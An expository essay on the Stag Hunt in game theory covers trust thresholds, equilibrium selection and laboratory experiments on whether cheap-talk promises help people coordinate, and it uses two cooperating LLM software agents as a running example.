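# The Stag Hunt among AI agents: trust, joint tasks and the safe solo option

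## How the Stag Hunt differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stag Hunt is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Players do best by working together on a task that none of them can manage alone, but each can instead settle for a smaller reward that needs nobody's help. A player who commits to the joint task when the others don't gets the worst result, so two players who would both like to cooperate may both decline to.

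Two AI agents maintain the same piece of software. Each is an LLM agent, meaning a large language model that reads a description of its situation and whose output a program carries out as an action. Together they could replace an old data format and make the software much faster, but only if one rewrites the part that saves the data while the other rewrites the part that loads it. An agent that does its half alone has to throw the work away. Each could instead fix small bugs by itself for a modest but certain gain. Each would prefer to do its half of the rewrite if it knew its partner was doing the other half, but neither sees the other's choice until both have committed.

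The name "Stag Hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. Rousseau imagined early humans hunting a deer, each aware that he must keep to his post. If a hare passed within reach of one of them, he would chase it and, once he had caught it, care little that his companions had lost their deer. This hunter does not weigh risks, since Rousseau thought such people had no foresight, even for the next day.

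Later writers asked whether hunters with foresight would still leave their posts. In *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Skyrms (2001) supposed that each hunter chooses between stag and hare, that nobody can catch a stag alone, and that the chance of catching a hare doesn't depend on what anyone else does. He put the value of a hare at 3, a share of the stag at 4 and a lone stag hunt at 0. With these payoffs, a pessimist hunts hare, and so does someone who has no idea what the other hunter will do. Skyrms argued that rational players can still hunt stag together, but that they need "a measure of trust" to do it.

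Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume, who wrote of two men rowing a boat (one who rows alone wastes his effort) and of two neighbours draining a meadow they own in common. Skyrms also thought the Stag Hunt was the right model for the social contract. Everyone living without a social contract is one stable state, everyone living under one is another, and the problem is how to move from the first to the second.

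### Payoffs and stable outcomes

The payoff table below lists what one of the two software agents gets from each combination of choices, with "stag" for the joint rewrite and "hare" for the solo bug fixes. The game is symmetric, so one agent's payoffs are enough.

| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent chooses stag | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Agent chooses hare | T = 3 | P = 2 |

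The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. An agent that chooses hare gets 3 if its partner chooses stag but 2 if its partner also chooses hare, because two agents fixing bugs would have to queue for the same test machine. Skyrms also allowed for the possibility that hunters who both chase hares may get in each other's way.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In this table, the best response is to match the partner, since stag earns 4 rather than 3 when the partner chooses stag, and hare earns 2 rather than 0 when the partner chooses hare. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The table has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, one where both choose stag and one where both choose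 hare. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant because it gives every player more than the hare equilibrium does. Any game with R > T ≥ P > S is a Stag Hunt with this structure. Skyrms's numbers, with T and P both equal to 3, are a special case.

T could rise from 3 to 5, with everything else unchanged, if the agent that stays with its bug fixes could also claim credit for its partner's half-finished rewrite.

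| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 5 | P = 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the ordering T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two arrested robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. In the table above, an agent that defects gets 5 instead of 4 if its partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if its partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Both agents defect and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both cooperated.

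The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the argument for defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma requires each player to know only its own payoffs, and nothing about its partner. In a Stag Hunt, a player may not know what to do even if it knows every payoff and knows that its partner is perfectly rational.

### The trust threshold

Let q be the probability an agent assigns to its partner choosing stag. With the payoffs in the first table, stag is worth 4q on average, since it pays 4 if the partner also chooses stag and nothing otherwise. Hare is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Stag is therefore at least as good as hare when 4q ≥ 2 + q, which means the agent must think its partner is at least 2/3 likely to choose stag.

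The same steps work for any Stag Hunt. Stag is worth choosing when

qR + (1 − q)S ≥ qT + (1 − q)P.

Collecting the terms gives q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S), and the lowest q that satisfies this is the trust threshold:

q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The threshold depends on two differences. R − T is what an agent loses by choosing hare when its partner has chosen stag, and P − S is what it loses by choosing stag when its partner has chosen hare. The formula does not include R − P, the amount by which the joint outcome beats the safe one. If both payoffs in the left-hand column rise by 100, so that R is 104 and T is 103, two agents that both choose stag get 52 times what they would get from both choosing hare, but each still needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will choose stag. Raising the payoff for hunting stag together lowers the threshold only if an agent that chooses hare while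 its partner chooses stag doesn't get the same increase.

The size of the loss from choosing stag alone can matter a great deal. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, compare two games that are identical except that a player who chooses stag alone loses 1 in the first and 100 in the second. (Their definition of the Stag Hunt is slightly looser and allows T to be below P, but the calculation is the same.) Both players choosing stag is an equilibrium in both games, but stag is the better choice only if the partner's probability of choosing it is above 1/3 in the first game and about 0.98 in the second. With the larger loss, a 3% chance that the partner won't choose stag is enough to make it a bad choice.

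Instead of the threshold q*, researchers often report the size of stag's basin of attraction. For a two-player game, Dal Bó and colleagues define this as the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still a best response, which is 1 − q*. In the software example it is one third, so hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that hare is the better choice against a partner equally likely to choose either option. At q = 1/2, stag is worth 2 and hare 2.5. If q* were below one half, stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

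In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses randomly, picking stag with probability q*. Each is then indifferent between its two options, so even a slight change in its confidence makes it prefer one.

This assumes that players care only about average payoffs. A risk-averse agent, which would accept a lower average to avoid a bad outcome, needs more confidence than the formula gives.

Changing T and nothing else shows how the Stag Hunt runs into the Prisoner's Dilemma.

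| T, with R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 | Trust threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | none |

At T = 4, an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At T = 5, the formula gives 2, which is not a probability. Defecting then beats cooperating by 2 − q, which is 2 if the partner is sure to defect and 1 if the partner is sure to cooperate, so no belief about the partner makes cooperating the better choice.

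### Fear and greed

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* names the two payoff differences involved here. Greed is T − R, the extra a player gets by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Fear is P − S, what a player loses by cooperating instead of defecting when the partner defects. The paper is explicit that these terms don't refer to anything a player feels, so they can also be used for programs.

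Fear is 2 in both tables above, but greed is −1 in the Stag Hunt and +1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a thesis on cooperation among learning agents, describes fear of a partner who won't cooperate as the only motive for defecting in the Stag Hunt, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma both fear and greed are motives to defect.

The distinction matters because a remedy for fear does little about greed. Suppose someone insures the software agents against lone failure, so that S rises from 0 to 2. In the Stag Hunt, the threshold falls to zero, and stag is at least as good as hare whatever the partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the insured agent gets 2 either way against a defector, but it still gets 5 rather than 4 by deserting a cooperator. If the agent instead receives proof that its partner will cooperate, stag is its best choice in the Stag Hunt,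 but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it now knows that deserting will earn it 5.

So agents can refuse to cooperate for different reasons in the two games. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that picks hare may be reasonably unsure that its partner will pick stag. If it picks hare even when it has every reason to be sure, it is making a mistake by its own payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is consistent with an agent's payoffs even when it trusts its partner completely.

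### How repetition turns one game into the other

Many situations that look like Prisoner's Dilemmas don't happen only once. Suppose the two agents play the game with payoffs 4, 5, 2 and 0, and after every round there is a 50% chance of another. Allow each agent just two strategies. It can always defect, or it can cooperate until its partner defects and then defect for good. (Skyrms calls this second strategy Trigger.)

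With a 50% chance of continuing after each round, the expected number of rounds is two. Two Trigger players cooperate throughout and each expect 4 × 2 = 8. Two players who always defect each expect 2 × 2 = 4. When an always-defector meets a Trigger player, the defector gets 5 in the first round and the Trigger player gets 0. Both then defect, earning 2 per round for an expected one more round, so the defector expects 7 in total and the Trigger player expects 2.

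| | Partner plays Trigger | Partner always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays Trigger | 8 | 2 |
| Agent always defects | 7 | 4 |

This is a Stag Hunt, with a trust threshold of 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3. It is the software agents' original problem with larger numbers, and Trigger has taken the place of stag. The chance of another round makes a great deal of difference:

| Chance of another round | Both play Trigger | Defector against Trigger | Both always defect | Trigger against defector | Trust threshold |
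| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5.7 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 | none |
| 50% | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 40 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 0.11 |

The repeated game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma when the chance of another round is below one in three. Above 60%, Trigger becomes the risk-dominant choice. Fear, the loss from playing Trigger against a defector, stays at 2 whatever the chance of another round, because the Trigger player is exploited only once. The loss from defecting against a Trigger player grows with that chance, from 1 at 50% to 17 at 90%.

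John Nash noted in comments on a 1950 experiment that a strategy of this kind is an equilibrium when the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats indefinitely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Skyrms finds the same idea, without the algebra, in Thomas Hobbes's reply to the "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements, which is that the Foole has forgotten the future. But Skyrms adds that this reply works on a Foole only if he believes that the people he deals with are not Fooles themselves. The prospect of future dealings turns the problem of cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma into the problem of cooperating in a Stag Hunt, which the players still have to solve.

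The conversion restricts players to two strategies, though real players could also forgive, or defect only now and then. It also fails if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. Cooperation then fails there and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. The agents must also recognise each other and remember what happened. An agent that begins every task with an empty memory, and leaves no record that others can read, is playing the one-shot game.

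Penalties have a similar effect. If an agent that deserts a cooperating partner has to pay 2, T drops from 5 to 3 and the payoffs again match the first table of this section. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), a conference paper on argumentation, claims that all the standard solutions to Prisoner's Dilemmas lead in practice to assurance games (another name for Stag Hunts), and that coordinating in those is difficult. "All" may be too strong, because a large enough penalty on every defection would make cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does, and there would be no coordination problem. The examples here support the weaker claim that removing greed can leave fear unchanged.

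### More than two players

Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. A simple calculation supports this view, at least if everyone has to take part. Suppose four agents can each earn 3 alone, or 10 each if all four join in, and an agent that joins an incomplete team gets 0. If an agent thinks that each of the other three will independently join with probability t, its expected payoff from joining is 10t³, which exceeds 3 when t is above about 0.67.

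van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, give the general formula for n players, in which the value of joining is an average over every possible number of others who join. If the task needs everyone, it shrinks to the prize times t raised to the power n − 1. With the safe option still worth 3 and success worth 10, the required confidence in each other player goes up like this:

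| Players, all of them needed | Required confidence in each of the others |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

In every row, the agent needs a 30% chance that the whole team turns up. As the team grows, the agent must be more confident in each member to reach that 30%.

The requirement of 67% confidence in each of the other agents depends on two assumptions. The first is that a single absence ruins the task. If any three of the four agents were enough, with the same 10 for each that joined, an agent would need at least two of the other three to join, and the required confidence in each would drop to about 36%. The second is that the agents choose independently. If the other three were copies of one model reading the same instructions, they might well all join or all stay away. If their choices always matched, a 30% chance that they join would be enough.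 Knowing how reliable each agent is separately is therefore not enough to judge whether joining is wise.

### Which equilibrium should rational players choose?

The Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, one of them better for everybody. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten came close to saying that rational players will simply choose the better one. Their theory included both payoff dominance and risk dominance, and ranked payoff dominance higher. According to van Damme and Carlsson, they did this knowing that its justification was questionable.

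A common defence of payoff dominance is that the players know they would agree on stag if they could talk, so they can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person, when the theory was supposed to explain what separate individuals do. They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if a certain other person accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is the better equilibrium, but the trust threshold is 0.9, and Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk it over.

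In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) dropped the priority he had given to payoff dominance and made risk dominance the relevant criterion for the Stag Hunt. He proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, using these measurements to estimate a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and taking the most probable equilibrium as the solution.

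*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a different argument for hunting hare, based on the fact that nobody knows the payoffs exactly. In a global game, chance draws the actual payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes the result with a small error. For example, suppose a shared stag is worth 1, hunting stag alone is worth 0, and a hare is worth x, which depends on how many hares are in the forest. Each of two hunters looks around and estimates x with a small error. Assume that before they look, every value of x over a wide range, including some below 0 and some above 1, is equally likely.

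A hunter who estimates that a hare is worth more than 1 hunts hare whatever the other does. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 1, the other's is as likely to be higher as lower, so there is at least an even chance that the other hunts hare. Hunting stag is therefore worth at most 1/2 on average, and the hunter should take the hare, which is worth about 1. The same is true for an estimate slightly below 1, and once both hunters know that, the same reasoning applies to slightly lower estimates. This continues as long as a hare is worth more than 1/2.

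At the other end, a hunter whose estimate is below 0 always hunts stag, and the mirror image of the argument extends this to every estimate below 1/2. So each hunter hunts stag if the estimate is below 1/2 and hare if it is above. The trust threshold in this game equals x, so the hunters always make the risk-dominant choice. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so they can be arbitrarily small. Van Damme and Carlsson prove this for two-player, two-choice games in general. In the software example, where the threshold is 2/3, slightly uncertain agents who reason this way would both fix bugs.

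I doubt many real hunters reason like that, one might object, and van Damme and Carlsson cheerfully concede that Rousseau credited his hunters with far less rationality than their proof requires. The result is also less general than it looks. With two players, risk dominance and the argument from noisy payoffs agree. With more than two they can part company, as van Damme and Carlsson show by comparing their own approach with Harsanyi and Selten's and with two variants by Werner Güth and a co-author. Applied to the four agents who can have 3 alone or 10 together, the four rules give this:

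| Rule | What it assumes about the other three | Value of joining | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each joins independently with probability 0.7 | 3.43 | Stag |
| Güth's deviation stability | They act as one, with even odds | 5 | Stag |
| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance dominance | Each joins independently with probability 0.5 | 1.25 | Hare |
| Noisy payoffs | 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them join, all equally likely | 2.5 | Hare |

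Every row uses the same payoffs. The rows differ in the assumed belief about the others, particularly about how strongly the others' choices are correlated.

Even with two players, the result depends on the kind of uncertainty they face. Yildiz's MIT lecture notes, *Global Games*, cover a case where the players also have fairly precise information about the payoffs in advance. If that prior information and their private observations become more precise together, in the right proportion, the cutoff can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so either equilibrium can result. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the original argument to any number of players and actions. There is still a unique outcome as the errors in the players' observations approach zero, but which outcome it is may depend on fine details of those errors.

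van Damme and Carlsson supply a counterexample of their own. Suppose the hunters share no common uncertainty about the forest, and each simply has a small independent chance of running into an unusually tempting hare. Then everyone hunting stag, except when such a hare turns up, can remain an equilibrium even when ordinary hares are worth nearly as much as a share of the stag. They say that nobody can decide in the abstract which kind of uncertainty is the right one to assume. It depends on the case.

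Game theory doesn't settle whether an agent in a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/3 should choose stag. An agent may reason well from limited trust in its partner and choose hare, or choose stag without grounds for its confidence.

### Two routes to assurance

Such agents will choose the joint task only if something raises an agent's belief that its partner will join above the threshold, or lowers the threshold to the agent's current belief.

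Messages, a record of past behaviour and knowledge of how the partner works can all make an agent more confident that its partner will choose stag. But an agent loses nothing by making a promise, and one that intends to choose hare still gains if its partner chooses stag (3 instead of 2 in the software example), so it has a reason to promise stag anyway. Skyrms identified a larger gap in the usual theory of rational choice, which can determine what a hunter should do once his beliefs have changed but doesn't explain how or why they would change. Accounts of learning are attempts to explain those changes.

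Lowering the threshold requires changing the payoffs. In the software example, the threshold starts at 2/3. It falls to 1/2 if an agent receives 1 for a rewrite that its partner abandons, or if an agent no longer gets an extra point for fixing bugs while its partner attempts the rewrite. Raising the reward for a finished rewrite from 4 to 6, for the agents that took part, lowers the threshold to 2/5. Reducing P, the payoff when both agents choose the safe option, from 2 to 1 also lowers it to 1/2, but leaves both agents worse off if they still choose that option.

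Insurance against lone failure also differs from reassurance in that it protects an agent even if its partner has never heard of the insurance. If someone persuades one agent that its partner will do the rewrite, but the partner has heard nothing and fixes bugs instead, the persuaded agent gets 0.

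## Human experiments: when a promise to cooperate is believed

Economists have run Stag Hunts with paid volunteers since the early 1990s. The volunteers study a table of payoffs that gives the options neutral names, such as "1" and "2", and then everyone chooses at once. They usually change partners each round, so they get used to the game without getting to know a partner. Nobody tells them how likely the others are to choose stag, so they start with some belief about that and revise it as they play.

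### Play without messages

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a version of the stag hunt for many players. Each player picks a whole number, which can be thought of as effort. A player's payoff is *a* times the lowest number picked in the group, minus *b* times the player's own number, where *a* is larger than *b*. Everyone does best if all pick the highest number, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to pick the same lower number.

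Going one number higher always costs b and earns a only if everyone else has gone at least as high. The move is worthwhile if the chance that they have is above b/a, so a larger group again requires more confidence in each member. If b is half of a, a player needs 50% confidence in a single partner but about 95% in each of fourteen who choose independently. Groups behaved roughly as this suggests. According to Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, small groups that stayed together converged on the best outcome and large groups failed to. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, interpreted the pattern as a result of strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about what the other players will do.

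If uncertainty about the partner is what prevents cooperation, games with the same trust threshold should be about equally hard. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) tested three games that all have a threshold of 0.8 but differ in how much payoff a player loses by choosing wrongly. Sixty-four people played each game for 75 rounds, paired at random within groups of eight. The table rescales the payoffs so that stag earns 45 if the partner also chooses it and 0 if not. The stag rates come from data that Dal Bó and colleagues collected, and the first row also includes a later experiment with the same game.

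| Hare pays, if partner chooses stag / hare | Cost of wrongly choosing hare / stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 / 12 | 3 / 12 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 / 20 | 5 / 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 35 / 40 | 10 / 40 | 53% | 31% |

In all three games, fewer than 80% of people chose stag in the first round, so hare was the better choice against a random partner. Against a partner with a 70% chance of choosing stag, choosing stag earned on average 1.5 points less than hare in the first game and 5 points less in the third. People switched to hare faster in games where staying with stag lost them more points.

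The games also differ in how much hare's payoff depends on the partner. Stag's payoff varies by 45 points in every game, while hare's varies by 30 points in the first and only 5 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports an experiment that separates the effects of the two differences. When the relative size of these variations stayed constant, a larger loss from choosing wrongly had no effect on how often people chose stag. When hare's payoff became steadier and the loss stayed constant, people chose hare much more often. The size of the loss did affect how closely people responded to what they had seen in earlier rounds, as Battalio and colleagues had also found.

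The evidence that people choose the steady hare because they dislike risk is weak. Dal Bó and colleagues paid some of their subjects with a chance of winning $35, which rose by one percentage point for each point they earned. Someone paid this way should want the highest average number of points, however much they dislike risk. By the last round, these subjects played no differently from those paid directly in money.

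That was part of a larger attempt to find out what predicts stag. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments, with 970 people in all, and found that the stag rate went up as the threshold went down. But most of those experiments used thresholds between 2/3 and 4/5, so they ran a new one in which 70 people each played sixteen games side by side for fifteen rounds. R was always 90 and P always 60. Six of the sixteen games show the pattern:

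| T | S | Trust threshold | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

The threshold affects how often people choose stag, especially once they have some experience, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. People chose stag less often in the game with a threshold of 0.47, where it is risk-dominant, than in the one with a threshold of 0.80, where it isn't. Results also varied widely between groups playing the same game. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10 (threshold 0.43), one group finished with more than 90% choosing stag and another with less than 20%. When people played only the game with T = 65 and S = 20, instead of sixteen games including it, the stag rate rose with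 experience to a high level. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that sixteen games at once were harder to think about, but people chose stag about as often in a single game with five options per player, which should also be harder, as in the two-option version.

### Adding a promise

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) tested whether letting people talk first helps them cooperate. They used what economists call cheap talk, messages that are free to send and not binding. In their Stag Hunt, both players got 1,000 if both chose stag, a lone stag hunter got 0, and hare paid 800 whatever the partner did. Stag therefore had the higher expected payoff only if the partner was more than 80% likely to choose it. Without messages, no pair reached the stag outcome in the later rounds. That rose to 53% when one player could announce an intention and about 90% when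 both could.

The sender of a one-way promise hears nothing back, so after promising stag they still need to be 80% sure that the receiver will act on the promise. With two-way messages, each player can reassure the other. Charness obtained the data for the first eleven rounds, which Cooper and colleagues had not reported, and found that receivers answered a promise of stag with stag 82% of the time, just above the 80% needed. In those early rounds 65% of pairs reached the stag outcome, more than in later rounds, so one-way promises worked less well as people gained experience.

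### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann had argued two years earlier, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), that a promise to hunt stag should often have no effect at all. His example is a Stag Hunt with these payoffs:

| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player chooses stag | 9 | 0 |
| Player chooses hare | 8 | 7 |

The threshold is 7/8. Suppose a player can say "stag" or "hare" before choosing, and that the partner might believe it.

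A player who plans to hunt stag wants the partner to do the same, because the player gets 9 if the partner hunts stag and 0 if not. So the player says "stag".

A player who plans to hunt hare gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner hunts hare. This player also says "stag", because being believed earns 1 more.

The partner can work this out too. If everyone says "stag" whatever they intend, hearing it is no evidence of what the sender will do. A partner who was 60% confident before the message should still be 60% confident after it. That is well short of 7/8, so the partner should hunt hare. The partner can infer from the message only what the sender wants them to do, which they already knew from the payoffs. Harsanyi credited this argument with changing his mind about payoff dominance.

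The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin introduced a distinction between self-committing and self-signalling messages. A message is self-committing if the sender does best by carrying it out when they expect the partner to believe it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the partner to believe it when, and only when, it is true. In Aumann's game, "stag" is self-committing, because a sender whose partner believes it gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare. But it isn't self-signalling, because a sender who plans to hunt hare also wants the partner to believe it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-committing nor self-signalling.

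The objection depends on the difference between T and P, which is the extra amount a hare hunter gets when the partner hunts stag rather than hare. The difference is 1 in Aumann's game and in the example of the two software agents. It is zero in the game that Cooper and colleagues used, where a hare hunter gets 800 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing by falsely saying "stag". That removes the reason to discount the promise, but it doesn't show that the promise is honest, because a hare hunter loses nothing by lying either. A slight preference for telling the truth would be enough to stop a hare hunter from lying.

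### Why a promise might work anyway

Farrell thought the strength of the objection depended on when the sender decides what to do. He found it compelling if the sender chooses before sending the message, but if the choice comes afterwards, Charness quotes him as saying, "matters are rather unclear". A sender who has said "stag" and thinks the partner believed it has a good reason to hunt stag. Farrell and Rabin later accepted the logic of Aumann's argument but still suspected that cheap talk would do a lot to help the two players both hunt stag.

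In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling suggest how it could. They assume people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest players, at level 0, don't understand the payoffs. They choose at random and truthfully say what they will do, since they have no reason to lie. A level-1 player believes the partner is at level 0, and a level-2 player believes the partner is at level 1.

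When only one player sends a message in a game with Aumann's payoffs, a level-1 receiver trusts the message and matches it. A level-1 sender expects the partner to choose at random, which gives hare an expected payoff of 7.5 and stag 4.5, so this sender announces hare and hunts it. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to match any message, so this sender announces stag and hunts it, for a payoff of 9. A level-2 receiver believes the message because they expect an honest level-1 sender.

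So two players who each think at least two steps ahead hunt stag together. This result depends on players having a very slight preference for honesty, which matters only when they are otherwise indifferent. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that without this preference, messages make no difference to anyone in the model. Aumann's conclusion then holds again, because nobody at the bottom of the chain of reasoning has any reason to be truthful.

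### Manchester: promises that people broke

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested the objection at the University of Manchester. Twenty people took part in each session and played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer, saw each other's answer and then chose. The instructions made clear that players did not have to do what they had announced.

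Game I was the game Cooper and colleagues had used. Game II had slightly different payoffs for hare, so that a hare hunter earned more if the partner hunted stag than if the partner also hunted hare. In Game III, a hare hunter earned less if the partner hunted stag.

| | Game I | Game II | Game III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R, T, P, S | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | 1000, 900, 700, 0 | 1000, 700, 900, 0 |
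| Trust threshold | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| What a hare hunter gains if the partner hunts stag | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| Pairs in which both promised stag | 148 | 130 | 25 |
| Pairs in which both then hunted stag | 137 (93%) | 32 (25%) | 18 (72%) |

Without messages, people drifted towards hare in both Game I and Game II. With messages, they made similar announcements in both games, and most promised stag. The share of all pairs that ended up hunting stag together rose from 2% without messages to 70% with them in Game I, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in Game II.

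People also broke their promises for different reasons in the two games. In Game I, three quarters of those who promised stag and then hunted hare were responding to a partner who had announced hare, a prudent choice. In Game II, only 26% were responding to such an announcement. Most of the others hunted hare even though their partner had also promised stag.

Messages did some harm in Game II, where they raised the share of pairs in which one player hunted stag alone from 27% to 47%. These figures imply an average payoff of roughly 640 points with messages and 650 without, both below the 700 that people would have got by always hunting hare together. In Game I, the same calculation shows that messages raised the average from about 680 to about 890.

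The incentive to lie is a more plausible explanation for this than Game II's higher threshold. The threshold was 0.80 in Game I and 0.88 in Game II, so a player who put the chance of the other choosing stag between those values would have reason to choose stag only in Game I. But after an exchange of promises, 96% of choices in Game I were stag, against just under 50% in Game II. If people in Game II had kept their promises at the Game I rate, stag would have been the better choice under either threshold.

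In Game III, "stag" is self-signalling, so a promise to hunt stag should be highly credible, and when both players made that promise they usually kept it. Yet only about half of the announcements were for stag, and the group settled on hunting hare. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the payoff of 900 for hunting hare together, which was so close to 1,000 that many people used their message to secure it. They estimated that, given how people responded to announcements, announcing hare was the better policy as long as that payoff was above about 850.

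### Barcelona: promises that people kept

Charness ran a test in Barcelona without knowing of the Manchester one, and got nearly the opposite result. He used three games that Aumann's objection applies to. All three had R at 90 pesetas, T at 80 and P at 70, while S was 50, 10 or 0, giving thresholds of 0.67, 0.86 and 0.88. One player in each pair ticked a box on a slip of paper to state an intention, and the other received the slip. Both players then made their choices.

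Senders promised stag 315 times out of 330. They kept the promise 94% of the time, and receivers responded with stag equally often. Both players hunted stag in 90% of the pairs in which the sender had promised it. In sessions without messages, only 13% to 21% of pairs did so, depending on the game. With messages, the value of S made almost no difference, even though it changes the threshold substantially.

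To check whether people in Barcelona just didn't like breaking a written promise, Charness ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same slips of paper. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but about one in ten of them did so. Receivers nearly always defected too. So people in this group were willing to lie in writing when they stood to gain, and they expected others to do the same.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In a further set of sessions, senders committed themselves to stag or hare first and filled in the message afterwards, and everyone knew it. The payoffs were unchanged. Senders still promised stag 82% of the time, but now both players hunted stag after only 46% of those promises. Of the 95 senders who had already chosen hare, 63 said "stag", just as Aumann predicted. (The other 32 told the truth, which he didn't predict.)

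Groups varied widely around this average. Charness had divided people into groups of six who played only among themselves. Of the six groups that chose first and wrote the message afterwards, two hunted stag almost throughout, two quickly gave it up and two were still mixed after ten rounds. Their results differed significantly from the groups that sent the message first, but not from the groups without messages. With only six groups, the second comparison could easily miss a real effect.

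### Explaining the difference

The Manchester players announced their moves before choosing them, so Farrell's point about timing can't explain why they broke their promises when players in Barcelona kept theirs. Charness suggests three other explanations.

One possible explanation is that messages were two-way in Manchester and one-way in Barcelona, and a promise is harder to interpret when both players are making one. But two-way messages worked better in the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, and the model by Ellingsen and Östling predicts the same for Aumann's payoffs unless at least two thirds of the players are at level 1. One-way messages can also fail. Ellingsen and Östling cite a later experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, with somewhat different payoffs, in which one-way messages led to the stag outcome 52% of the time.

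Another possibility is that a mark on paper is more convincing than a number on a screen. The Prisoner's Dilemma sessions show that paper isn't enough by itself, but Charness grants that it could still be more convincing in the Stag Hunt, where a player gives up much less by keeping a promise.

The third is that the two groups of students expected different things of each other. Play without messages provides some evidence for this. In the Barcelona game with the same threshold as Game II, people chose stag 29% of the time, compared with 19% in Manchester. The Barcelona players also met partners from a group of only six, so a habit of keeping promises could spread quickly, whereas nobody in Manchester met the same person twice.

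The incentives also differed. A hare hunter in Manchester gained 200 points from a partner's trust, a fifth of what the stag outcome paid, while in Barcelona the gain was 10 pesetas, a ninth of the stag payoff. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Whatever the cause, people in both places were right about how much to trust each other. In Manchester, players in Game II who had exchanged promises of stag hunted stag about half the time. That was well below the 0.88 probability needed to make hunting stag worthwhile, so hunting hare was sensible. In Barcelona, senders kept a promise of stag 94% of the time, so it was sensible for receivers to hunt stag in all three games. Both trust and distrust can last, because people's reason to keep a promise of stag depends on whether they expect their partner to hunt stag too.

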